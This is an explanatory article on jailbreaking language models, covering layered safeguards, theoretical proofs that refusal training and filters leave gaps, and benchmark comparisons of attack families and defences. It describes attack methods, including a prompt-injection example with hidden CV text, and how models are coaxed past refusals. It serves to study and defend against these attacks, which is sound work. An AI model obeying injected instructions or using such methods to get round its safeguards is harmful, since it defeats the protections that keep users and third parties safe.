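# Jailbreaking deployed language models: how attacks work, why prompt-level defences fail, and whether attempting one is wrong

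## What a jailbreak is and what protections it has to get past

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. Language models are the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They generate text one small piece at a time, and their developers train them to give useful answers. Developers also put protections in place so that the models refuse some requests, such as those for help with biological weapons or malicious software. By February 2023, little more than two months after ChatGPT's public release, users were getting round its rules.

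The word "jailbreak" is older than chatbots. Unix-like operating systems can confine a program to one part of the file system, and the term may come from FreeBSD, which calls this confinement a "jail". Breaking out gives access to files that the administrator meant to keep out of reach. The term became popular when iPhone owners "jailbroke" their phones to install software that Apple had not approved, and it spread to game consoles. The comparison with language models is loose, because jailbreaking a phone alters its software, whereas people normally jailbreak a chat model by typing text, which leaves the model unchanged.

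### How a service answers or refuses a request

Suppose a user asks a commercial chat service to write ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand money for the key. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, lists ransomware among the uses that the protections around its Claude Fable 5 model should always block.

The developer's first chance to stop the request came in pretraining, long before the user typed it. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. A developer could leave everything about malicious software out of that collection, but this would also remove a lot of useful material, since ransomware consists largely of encryption and file handling, which honest programmers need every day.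 The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) catalogues the protections that members of this industry association use or are researching, along with their known limits. The Forum warns that removing all material with both good and bad uses "would severely degrade model usefulness". Filtering can also fail because a model may piece together a dangerous ability from documents that are individually harmless.

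Pretraining therefore leaves a model with broad abilities and no built-in safety. In refusal training, which comes next, the developer collects example conversations in which an assistant refuses a request for bomb-making instructions or answers an ordinary question helpfully, and trains the model to imitate them. Then people, or other AI systems working from written principles, compare alternative answers, and the developer trains the model to favour the preferred ones. After this, the model will usually refuse the ransomware request by itself. But the refusal is also generated text. Training has made it the likely response to that kind of request without removing the model's ability to write the program.

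Before the model processes a user's message, the service combines it with other text. The system prompt comes first and contains instructions from the operator, the business that runs the assistant. The conversation so far comes next, followed by the new message. A bank's system prompt might limit its assistant to questions about accounts and cards, which gives the model another reason to refuse to write ransomware. But the model receives the system prompt and the message as one stretch of text, with markers between the parts, and only training makes it give the system prompt priority.

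Many developers also run safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read the model's inputs, outputs or both and block those they classify as harmful. An input classifier could stop the ransomware request before the model responds, and an output classifier could cut the answer off partway through. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage system. A detector called a probe, which uses very little compute, examines the model's internal activity during every exchange. Exchanges it flags go to a stronger classifier that uses more compute and evaluates the question and answer together. The probe can flag harmless exchanges fairly often because a flag leads only to this second check.

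What the user sees after a block depends on the service. With Fable 5, the user gets a notice and the request goes to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls these deliberate false positives a "safety margin" and accepts that people doing routine debugging will sometimes be blocked.

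If the request gets past all of this and the user has the program, the developer can still find out. It can store conversations and search them for patterns that no single message would reveal. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* explains that the company required 30 days' retention of customer data with Fable 5 for this reason. Staff can review what the automated systems flag, and the developer can end the session, close the account or, in severe cases, go to the police. These measures can't take the ransomware back, but they limit what the same person can do next and help the developer find the weakness it needs to fix. A ban is only as effective as the service's identity checks, since a banned user may open another account.

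Developers stack these layers because they expect each of them to fail sometimes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists a similar set: training the model to behave well, containing it in closed test environments, blocking, and monitoring. But protection varies a lot between companies. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI models, attacked four leading models under identical conditions. Two withstood the attacks, and the other two each broke for under $300. Built-in safeguards can be very weak. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), attackers with little skill got past the built-in safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro at rates of 98 to 100 per cent in every area tested.

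There is much less evidence about the outermost layers. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* observes that current evaluations concentrate on model-level safeguards and do not cover the whole stack, which includes access controls and later monitoring. A high attack success rate in such a test therefore does not show how long a real attacker would have kept their account.

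### What is not a jailbreak

In a jailbreak the user works against the developer, whereas in a prompt injection someone else works against the user or the operator by hiding instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email. For example, a job applicant might put white text on the white background of a CV, telling any AI system that screens it to give a high rating. The recruiter doesn't see the text and has asked for nothing forbidden, but the model follows the instructions in the CV when it should only assess it. The two kinds of attack can overlap, because hidden text may itself contain a jailbreak. Many writers also call it "direct" prompt injection when users override an operator's instructions by typing new ones.

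Someone who holds a model's weights can also retrain it on examples of compliance instead of refusal. The Frontier Model Forum reports that a few dozen examples are sometimes enough to undo the safety training. *SoK*, a survey of 272 studies by Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), lists such retraining among jailbreak techniques. The narrower usage, which reserves the word for inputs, is practical because it separates attacks a developer can hope to block from retrained copies of the model that are outside its control.

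Developers sometimes give vetted customers a version of a model with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5. Someone who steals such a customer's account may get a forbidden answer just by asking for it, without tricking the model, which is a failure of access control. A good deal of misuse requires neither theft nor a jailbreak, because the user can ask an innocent-looking question and do something harmful with the answer.

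People also use "jailbreaking" for coaxing a model into revealing its system prompt. Anthropic does not try to prevent this and publishes Claude's system prompts itself, so doing this to Claude is not a jailbreak under the definition above.

Harder disagreements concern which layer an attack must get past to count as a jailbreak. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) stated without qualification that someone had bypassed the model's restriction on cyberattacks within days of its release. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported the company's reply that an AI hacker's claimed success was not a real jailbreak. Such disputes are hard to settle without distinguishing the layers. If a prompt overcomes the model's own refusal but a classifier blocks the output, the result could be called a jailbreak of the model but not yet of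 the service. The risk to other people depends on what reaches the user.

### What the attacker can see and change

The difficulty of an attack depends heavily on how much access the attacker has to the model. Hong and colleagues describe this access using the usual terms from computer security. A black-box attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs. A grey-box attacker also gets some other signals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. A white-box attacker has the model itself.

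| Position | What the attacker sees | What the attacker can change | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | The answers | The messages | Every layer the service has |
| Programming interface | The answers, sometimes word probabilities | The messages, usually the system prompt, sometimes the settings for choosing words | Refusal training, the developer's classifiers, monitoring, bans |
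| Weights | All of the model's internal computations | Everything, including the weights | Whatever training left in the model, until the attacker removes it |

Other companies' software uses a model through its programming interface. An attacker can use the same interface to automate attempts, since a script can send thousands of variations of a prompt, while a person at a chat window sends a few dozen. Some services also let customers retrain a hosted model on their own data, which gives attackers another way to get past its protections. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers screen these customers or their data.

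An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to an input would make a compliant answer more likely, and adjust the input step by step. A guest on *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a CyberScoop podcast episode from September 2026, described jailbreaks that researchers found on small models with public weights and that then worked directly on leading commercial systems. Keeping a hosted model's weights secret therefore does not limit attackers to black-box search.

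Open-weight models, whose weights are public, also lack most of these layers once downloaded. The classifiers, conversation records and accounts are on the developer's servers, so someone who downloads the weights gets none of them and has no account to lose. The downloaded model does retain the effects of data filtering and refusal training, but the new owner can tamper with the refusal training. In May 2026 researchers removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 and Google's Gemma 3 within minutes, on consumer hardware. The developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. A company that builds a public service on an open-weight model can add its own classifiers, which will restrain its customers but not the company itself or anyone else who runs the model privately.

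### Narrow and universal jailbreaks, and defences in the prompt

A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour, or a few. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of forbidden requests, though one that works on one company's model may fail on another's. Developers fear universal jailbreaks most because, as Anthropic explains, when causing harm takes several steps, a broad technique is more likely to cover all of them. An attacker with a narrow jailbreak may get help with one step but not the next.

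Anthropic adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak, which gets a request through only the safety margin, so the user obtains something that the classifiers were set to block but that was probably harmless. The seriousness of a jailbreak depends on more than its breadth. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported on a Frontier Model Forum proposal to grade jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Capability gain is what a jailbreak lets an attacker do that other available tools would not.

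Prompt-level defences add to, rewrite or screen the text that goes into a model, without changing the model or checking its answers. Hong and colleagues describe filters that analyse the wording of a message or try to infer the intent behind it. Other methods paraphrase the message, in the hope that rewording will disable a carefully built attack, or mark off untrusted passages so that the model treats them as material rather than instructions. The simplest method appends a safety instruction, and its effect depends heavily on the exact wording.

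Prompt-level defences are cheap and don't need access to the weights, so they appeal to businesses that build on somebody else's model. A classifier that reads only the input is also a prompt-level defence, but one that reads the answer as well is not. The difference is substantial because a filter on the output can check the model's actual answer instead of having to predict it from the question.

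### Two separate questions

People often confuse the question of how well a model's protections hold with the question of whether a user who tries to get past them does wrong. Experiments can at least partly answer the first by measuring how often attacks succeed and how much effort they take. The second depends on things that success rates don't measure, such as what the user wanted, whether the developer had agreed to the attempt, and who could have been harmed.

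The person who asked for ransomware would not be excused if the classifier had blocked every attempt. A programmer whose harmless debugging question falls into the safety margin might reword it until it goes through. That is a minor jailbreak and a small failure of the classifier, but it is hard to name anyone the programmer has injured. Permission can also distinguish two people who do exactly the same thing. Before Fable 5's release, Anthropic had the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own teams attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. A stranger sending the same prompts would have produced the same technical evidence, but without permission. Permission is harder to get from some developers than from others. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete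 route for reporting a jailbreak.

A model's protections matter to whether attempting a jailbreak is wrong, because the harm an attempt risks depends partly on what the remaining layers would catch. But they don't settle the moral question. Weak protection doesn't make an attempt permissible, and the strength of a filter is little evidence of whether the request was a bad one.

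## Why trained refusal and filters leave gaps, in theory

Theoretical work on jailbreaks starts from the fact that refusal training leaves a model able to answer the requests it refuses. Some of this work explains why safety training has failed on particular models. The rest proves that certain protections must fail under stated assumptions, and these proofs apply to a real service only as far as it meets those assumptions.

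### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails, and much of the later literature uses them to classify attacks.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" calls one cause competing objectives. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these goals can conflict. Suppose a developer trains a homework tutor to explain methods without giving away answers, and also to follow any instruction about format. A pupil asks for the explanation in the form of a completed marking sheet. The tutor can't complete the sheet without giving the answer, so it must break one of the two rules, and which one depends on how strongly training reinforced each. An attacker using this type of jailbreak words a harmful request so that refusing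 it would go against something else that training rewarded.

The other cause is mismatched generalisation, which involves no conflict. Pretraining is far broader than safety training, so a model has abilities that its safety training did not cover. Suppose the tutor's developer wrote every example of withholding an answer in English, and a pupil writes in Welsh. The model learned Welsh in pretraining and can follow instructions in it, but it was never trained to withhold answers in it, so it may just solve the sum.

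Wei and colleagues tested the idea of competing objectives by changing the part of each attack thought to conflict with refusal. One attack steered OpenAI's GPT-4 into opening its answer with an agreeable phrase, and it got forbidden answers to 22 per cent of 32 harmful requests. When a neutral greeting replaced the phrase, the rate fell to 6 per cent. Another attack ruled out the usual wording of refusals and worked on 25 per cent of the requests, but on none when its rules were reversed. The altered prompts had much the same length and structure as the originals, so the attacks probably worked because of the conflict with refusal.

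Their best evidence for mismatched generalisation came from comparing two models. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read a certain encoding of text, so it mostly misunderstood harmful requests written in it. The newer, more capable GPT-4 could read the encoding but had not learned to refuse such requests reliably, and it answered about a third of them.

Training against known attacks helped only against those attacks. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack in the study, yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks worked. The researchers also tried the three best attacks on 317 requests they had not seen while designing the attacks. At least one of the three worked on 96 per cent of these requests against GPT-4 and 99 per cent against Claude. Developers have long since replaced these models, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The researchers checked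 whether answers were on topic, but not how good they were. The companies kept their training data private, so the researchers could test the two causes only indirectly.

Wei and colleagues drew two conclusions that don't depend on the particular models. The first is that making models larger will not solve the problem. Competing objectives come from the training goal itself, which typically penalises a model for drifting far from its pretrained version, and mismatched generalisation may get worse as models gain abilities. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) examines the related question of how much any training method could improve a given pretrained model on a given measure of good behaviour. Its limits assume an ideal measure, which no developer has. Wei and colleagues' second conclusion is that protections need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect,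 which they called "safety-capability parity". For example, a filter that can't read Welsh won't recognise a forbidden request written in Welsh.

Later researchers have mostly added to this account. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) calls it a prominent hypothesis and describes the reasons for failure as still poorly understood. The paper adds a third cause, lack of robustness. Safety training may have covered a type of request with too few examples, so that a small change in wording is enough to make the model answer. In the tutor's case, the pupil would ask in plain English for the kind of answer the developer had trained it to withhold, and would get it by adding some stray characters at the end. The paper also adds a category for attacks that combine causes.

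*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested mismatched generalisation by combining attack techniques. It hypothesised that techniques a model resists individually can succeed together because the combination is further from anything in the safety training, and it reports results in support. These results are weaker evidence for that explanation than they may seem, because combined attacks would also do better if each technique slightly weakened the refusal, regardless of how far the attack was from the training examples.

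A comparison of defences suggests that mismatched generalisation is the harder of the two original causes to defend against. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list 19 earlier jailbreak detection methods and credit 18 with handling attacks through competing objectives, but only 10 with handling mismatched generalisation. Nobody can list everything that safety training left out, which makes those gaps harder to study than a conflict between instructions.

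### Refusal in the first few words

Both causes concern which requests a model refuses. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked at where in the answer the refusal happens. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of each token's probability given the ones before it. Training can therefore make a harmful answer very improbable by changing only the probability of its first token. In the extreme case, the first token has probability zero, but the rest would follow it with certainty. The model then never starts the answer itself, but will complete it if something else supplies the first token.

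Qi and colleagues found something close to this in two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma. On 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained Llama 2 opened with one of two stock phrases 96.1 per cent of the time. The version without safety training gave harmful output for 68.6 per cent of the instructions, but for only 2.1 per cent when the researchers made it start with a stock apology. Text that begins with an apology rarely goes on to help, so a few words of refusal made even this version look almost safe. The researchers also compared models with and without safety training token by token, and found large differences at the start of harmful answers and much smaller ones later.

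The safety-trained Llama 2 produced harmful content 42.1 per cent of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57 per cent of the time when given the first forty.

The usual training methods help explain this outcome. People who write example conversations don't write answers that start to help and then refuse. Later in training, the developer scores the model's own answers, and since these nearly always open with a refusal, the scoring hardly ever penalises the later part of a harmful answer. Shallow refusal also helps explain why retraining makes a model stop refusing so quickly. After six small updates on 100 harmful examples, the success rate of attacks on Llama 2 rose from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent.

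Qi and colleagues then trained Llama 2 on 256 artificial examples in which a harmful answer begins and abruptly turns into a refusal. When an attacker supplied the first five tokens of the answer, the success rate dropped from 42.1 to 2.8 per cent, and the training barely reduced the model's general usefulness. Against an attack that appends text found by automatic search, the rate dropped only from 36.5 to 18.4 per cent on the same instructions. The depth of refusal therefore explains only part of the vulnerability, and the search attack must also exploit something else.

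Two more recent studies refine the finding. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), researchers trained three models on safety examples in a deliberate order. This roughly tripled the total suppression of unsafe answers compared with a standard method, and suppression averaged over the 20th to 100th tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the study's scale. Shallow refusal is therefore a product of common training methods, and better ones can reduce it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal activity distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones increasingly clearly as the answer gets longer. The distinction is sharp when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and measure the activity there, but much fainter at the answer's own words. A defence that reads this activity can therefore detect a harmful answer deep into the text, even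 where the model no longer stops itself from continuing.

Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models, have found that refusal can depend on a small part of a model, such as a few thousand neurons or a single direction in its internal activity (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026, *Addition by Subtraction*).

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, give a mathematical reason to doubt that better training could make refusal depend only on the harmfulness of a request. A model turns its input into long lists of numbers. They take the tiny changes to these numbers that would move the model from refusing towards answering, and subtract whatever would alter the harmful meaning the model extracts from the request. If refusal depended only on that meaning, nothing would be left. Anything left is a "refusal-escape direction", a way to weaken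 the refusal without changing that meaning.

Chen and colleagues prove that the leftover is a sum of contributions from different parts of the network. Some come from fixed features of the design, such as the steps that rescale the numbers between layers, and vanish only under special conditions. Otherwise, the flexible parts of the network would have to cancel them, and the model also needs those parts to answer ordinary questions. This creates a trade-off between safety and usefulness if the proof's assumptions hold. Chen and colleagues assume that harmful meaning corresponds to a well-defined set of directions near each input. They also analyse smooth changes to the numbers, while a chat user can only swap one word for another. They don't estimate how much usefulness a developer would have to give up.

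### Behaviour that keeps some probability

If training only makes a behaviour rare, can a prompt always bring it back? Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that it can, under assumptions about how the model's behaviour is composed. They treat the model as a mixture of a well-behaved source of text and a badly behaved one:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

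Here P is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities under the bad and the good source, and α is the weight of the bad source before anyone has typed anything. Safety training makes α small. But a prompt is also evidence about which source the text comes from. Each sentence that is more typical of the bad source shifts weight towards it, by the ordinary rule for updating odds on evidence:

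new odds = old odds × (probability of the sentence under P₋ ÷ its probability under P₊)

Suppose a customer-service model's text comes from a mixture of a courteous source and a sarcastic one, with prior odds of one to a million for the sarcastic source. A user fills the prompt with sarcastic sentences, each four times as probable under the sarcastic source as under the courteous one.

| Sentences | Odds multiplied by | Odds of sarcastic to courteous | Weight of the sarcastic source |
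|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 1,024 | about 1 to 977 | 0.1% |
| 8 | 65,536 | about 1 to 15 | 6% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | about 1.05 to 1 | 51% |
| 12 | 16,777,216 | about 17 to 1 | 94% |

For the first five sentences, the model's behaviour barely seems to change. After ten, the odds of sarcasm are about even, and after twelve the model is mostly sarcastic. Better training adds surprisingly little work for the attacker. If the developer reduces the prior odds from one in a million to one in a billion, the attacker reaches even odds after fifteen sentences instead of ten. Each further thousandfold reduction adds five more sentences.

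The theorem gives this relation in general form. A misaligning prompt exists with a length, in sentences, of

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

where β measures how strongly each sentence favours the bad source, on average and on a logarithmic scale, and ε is how close the model's behaviour must come to that of the bad source. Behaviour has a score from −1 to +1. In the example β is log 4, or about 1.4, and for ε = 0.1 the formula gives 12.6, so thirteen sentences are enough.

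Several common precautions only lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. If the service generates 1,000 answers and shows the best-behaved one, the attacker in the example needs about five more sentences. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour lengthens the attack in proportion to its own length. In a conversation, the model's polite replies also count as evidence for the good source, so the attacker must write enough to outweigh them.

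In experiments with Llama 2, Wolf and colleagues estimated β at between 5 and 20. Even a β of 5 multiplies the odds by about 148 per sentence, so the factor of four seems cautious. They estimated that about three sentences would make the 13-billion-parameter chat model misbehave, and their tests roughly confirmed this. But nobody can extract the "bad source" from a real model, so they drew the prompts from a copy they had retrained to behave badly. They tested for disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are matters of tone and opinion that a single sentence can display. Working ransomware needs many correct sentences, and the theorem covers only the next one.

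A defender can challenge the assumption that α is above zero, though not easily. A language model normally gives every possible sentence at least a minute probability, but that isn't enough for the theorem to apply. The model must also contain a component that behaves badly whatever the prompt, and no test can show that training has removed such a component entirely. If dangerous material is left out of pretraining, the component may survive, but it will have no useful information about the omitted subject.

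A better target is the assumption that every sentence adds fresh evidence. Suppose training makes the model discount repeated pressure, so that the first sarcastic sentence multiplies the odds by 4, the next by 2, the next by the square root of 2, and so on, with each effect half the previous one on a logarithmic scale. The total multiplier then never exceeds 16, so prior odds of one in a million never rise above one in 62,500, however long the prompt. The discounting has to be steep, because Wolf and colleagues show that their argument still holds under some slower kinds of decline. Whether any training method achieves this is an empirical question. Their measurements suggest the opposite effect, with the estimated β about five times higher in the safety-trained model than in the untrained one. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with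 a prompt.

The service can also limit the length of prompts, or check the answer with an output classifier. The theorem is about what the model writes, which the classifier can still block.

### Filters that cannot recognise what they must block

Other proofs are about filters. The simplest argument, made in *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023), is that harmless parts can add up to a harmful whole. For example, a user can ask for the harmless parts of ransomware in separate conversations and assemble them elsewhere. Each answer is acceptable on its own, so a filter that judges one exchange at a time has nothing harmful to block.

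The attack works only if the user knows which parts to ask for and how to put them together. Glukhov and colleagues concede that this can make the attack pointless. A model that may output single letters can in principle supply any text, but only to someone who already knows what to spell. The more expertise the assembly takes, the less the attacker gains from the model. The attack also depends on the filter being unable to connect the conversations. A service that searches an account's past conversations may detect the pattern, unless the user spreads the requests over several accounts.

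Glukhov and colleagues also prove that a filter on outputs alone cannot work if the model can disguise its answers. Suppose the model can apply any reversible scrambling the user specifies, and the filter cannot determine which scrambling the user can undo. Then any harmless-looking answer might be a forbidden one in disguise, and a filter that must be certain has to block everything or nothing. Even a model with only two permitted answers, "yes" and "no", could pass on a forbidden text one binary digit at a time. At eight digits per character, though, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 separate error-free conversations. The result also doesn't apply to a filter that reads the question together with the answer, since the question contains the user's instructions for the disguise.

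Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, such as being malicious. Strictly, the theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. Antivirus software faces the same limit, but people use it because catching many malicious programs is still worthwhile. Glukhov and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and monitoring of users.

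Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider filters that have less computing power than the model they guard. Most filters do, because a service would be slow and expensive if it used as much computing power to check each message as to answer it. Their proof uses this gap to hide harmful prompts from the filter with a time-lock puzzle, which is a calculation that anyone can finish given enough time but that can't be sped up.

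For example, a puzzle might ask the solver to start with 2 and square it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77. The answer is 16. Whoever set the puzzle knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can use a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024. Dividing 1,024 by 6 × 10, the product of each factor less one, leaves a remainder of 4, and 2⁴ is 16. If the divisor is too large for others to factor, the setter can still get the answer almost at once, but nobody else has a known way to avoid doing all the squarings in order.

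In the proof, the attacker encrypts a forbidden request, using the solution to such a puzzle as the key, and hides the encrypted text in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough time to do the squarings that solve the puzzle, recover the request and carry it out. A filter that must finish much sooner cannot tell the prompt from an ordinary one.

Ball and colleagues prove only that some model exists for which no fast prompt filter works, and they build that model for the purpose. They acknowledge that it "may exhibit contrived behavior". No developer trains an assistant to look for encrypted orders in users' phrasing, so the theorem doesn't establish that any commercial model has this weakness. They answer that cryptographers have often dismissed contrived weaknesses too early, and give the example of a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain, which thieves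 used in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. A simpler version of the same gap has appeared in commercial models. GPT-4 could read encoded requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not, so a filter with the older model's abilities would have missed them.

Their theorem on output filters is stronger in one way, because it covers filters with more computing power than the model. But it applies only where harm is hard to recognise, since otherwise, as Ball and colleagues point out, an output filter is trivial to build. Their example of a hard case is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. Readable instructions for making a weapon are much easier to judge. They conclude that filters outside the model cannot guarantee safety, which does not rule out defences inside it. The probe in Anthropic's two-stage classifier system reads the model's internal activity, so the theorem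 doesn't cover it.

In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove, without using cryptography, that a defence that rewrites prompts cannot do all three of the following: treat similar prompts similarly, leave safe prompts unchanged, and make every output safe. In a simple example, prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1, each prompt's position is its danger score, and scores below 0.5 are safe. The defence must leave every point below 0.5 unchanged, however close to 0.5 it is. If the defence makes no sudden jumps, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, even though 0.5 is not safe. The researchers verified the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

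The proof is correct, but its premises exclude most real defences. The prompt that gets through in the example is only borderline. Proving that clearly dangerous prompts also get through requires the danger score to rise faster than the rewrite can lower it, which Bhatt and colleagues report for two of the three models they tested. More importantly, the theorem assumes that a defence makes no sudden jumps, and a filter makes one when it blocks a message. Bhatt and colleagues list blocklists, classifiers, output filters, human review and safety training among the defences to which the result does not apply. The theorem is a good reason to distrust a product advertised as making any prompt safe by gently rephrasing it.

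### How much an attack costs

Most of these proofs show that an attack exists, but not how long it takes to find, how much it costs or whether the answer is useful to the attacker. As far as the theorems hold at all, they apply equally to the leading models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks and to those that broke, even though that difference is most of what matters to a company deciding what to deploy.

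Wolf and colleagues come closest to estimating how much effort an attack takes, since their formula gives the length of an attack prompt. But even a short prompt may be hard to find. They found theirs by sampling from a badly behaved copy of the model, which requires the model's weights or a good substitute.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) examines the effort a jailbreak takes by modelling an attacker who sends many altered versions of a request and needs only one success. It then compares how well different systems hold out. The researchers tested open-weight models of intermediate size, because the leading ones were beyond their computing budget and the providers' terms forbade the tests. They also found that such estimates depend heavily on which judge counts the successes. When people checked a sample of answers from one small model, only 14 per cent of those that one automatic judge had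 marked as jailbreaks were harmful, compared with 79 per cent for another judge.

Repetition also shows why the limits of one layer don't determine how secure the whole service is. Suppose each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, independently of the others. A script that makes a thousand attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Now suppose that after each failure there is a 1 per cent chance that the service detects the attack and closes the account. The model and its filter are no stronger, but the attacker's chance of succeeding before losing the account falls to about 9 per cent. With ten accounts it rises to about 61 per cent, so in this example the difficulty of the attack depends mainly on how hard it is to open new accounts.

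## The main families of attack in comparative experiments

The effort a jailbreak takes also depends on the kind of attack. Comparative experiments examine this by running many attacks on the same models with the same harmful requests. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of known attacks at over 200, but most are variations on about ten ideas.

### How researchers sort the attacks

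Hong and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's access and then by what the attacker does. Someone who can only send messages may alter the wording of a request, search automatically for a wording that works, have another model write the prompt, or spread the request over several turns. They may also exploit a feature of the system, such as the randomness in how it picks words. Someone with the weights can also change the model or use its internal calculations to guide a search. Hong and colleagues separately list nine weaknesses in models, such as a tendency to follow instructions regardless of their source. Many attacks combine techniques, so an attack can have several labels.

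*Guarding the Guardrails*, by Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, sorts attacks into seven families by how the prompt misleads the model: impersonation and fiction, claims of special privileges, persuasion, overloading the model's attention, disguised text, conflicting goals, and "data poisoning". Data poisoning here means planting misleading material in the conversation, not in the training data. Chu and colleagues instead group attacks by where the attacker got the prompt, for example from a website or an automatic search.

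These schemes can classify the same attack differently. One method breaks a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, which the model then reassembles. Chu and colleagues class it as disguise, because it also substitutes harmless synonyms, while Hong and colleagues class it as splitting. Whether disguise attacks still work may therefore depend on which scheme is used.

### Seventeen attacks under the same conditions

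Chu and colleagues drew up 16 categories of forbidden use, such as terrorist content and political campaigning, from the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. They wrote or selected ten questions for each category, for a total of 160. They left out child endangerment because OpenAI warned them that it prohibits users from submitting such content for any purpose. They then ran 17 attacks on nine models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and three versions of Meta's Llama. Most of the automatic attacks were limited to 50 revisions of a prompt per question, and the same AI judge scored all the answers. The models date from 2022 to 2024, so the scores are out of date, but the pattern is still informative.

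Even without an attack, the models answered 42 per cent of the questions overall, including 94 per cent of those about concealing the use of AI and 3 per cent of those about illegal activities. The attacks raised the rate for illegal activities to 42 per cent on average, but lowered the rate for concealing AI use to 67 per cent. Some attacks probably made a question unreadable, and others looked so suspicious that the model refused questions it would otherwise have answered.

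Chu and colleagues also tested eight defences: a safety reminder added to the prompt, a check for improbable text, a method that deletes parts of a prompt and examines what remains, and five trained filters. The table gives the lowest and highest average success rates in each of their six groups of attacks. Some attacks need access to a model's weights, so their averages cover only the five open-weight models.

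| How the attacker gets the prompt | Attacks | No added defence | One small filter | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies hand-written prompts from the web | 3 | 43–62% | 0% | 0% |
| Disguises the question | 4 | 16–63% | 16–57% | 2–36% |
| Varies hand-written prompts by automatic search | 3 | 58–87% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Refines a prompt using feedback | 4 | 45–65% | 12–59% | 2–19% |
| Trains a model to write prompts | 2 | 34–56% | 0–29% | 0–4% |
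| Keeps the question but changes how the model picks words | 1 | 68% | not reported | not reported |

The most successful attack, with a success rate of 87 per cent, improved a hand-written prompt by random search. A single lightweight filter, Meta's Prompt-Guard, cut that rate to zero. The other attacks that used or started from hand-written prompts also had high success rates, but the filter cut all of them to zero or nearly zero.

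Copied jailbreak prompts are easy to block because they are long and look alike. Even the shortest of the three tested ran to about 380 tokens, while the average question had 15. A filter can learn to recognise such a prompt whatever question it contains. Llama 3.1 seems to have learned something similar in training, since it answered 39 per cent of the bare questions but none that were placed inside a copied prompt.

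With all eight defences in place, four attacks still worked on 16 to 36 per cent of the questions. All four produce varied, natural-sounding prompts without starting from a known jailbreak. Chu and colleagues counted the attacks and harmful answers that got through, but not the harmless requests the defences would block. We therefore can't tell from their results whether a business could use all eight at once.

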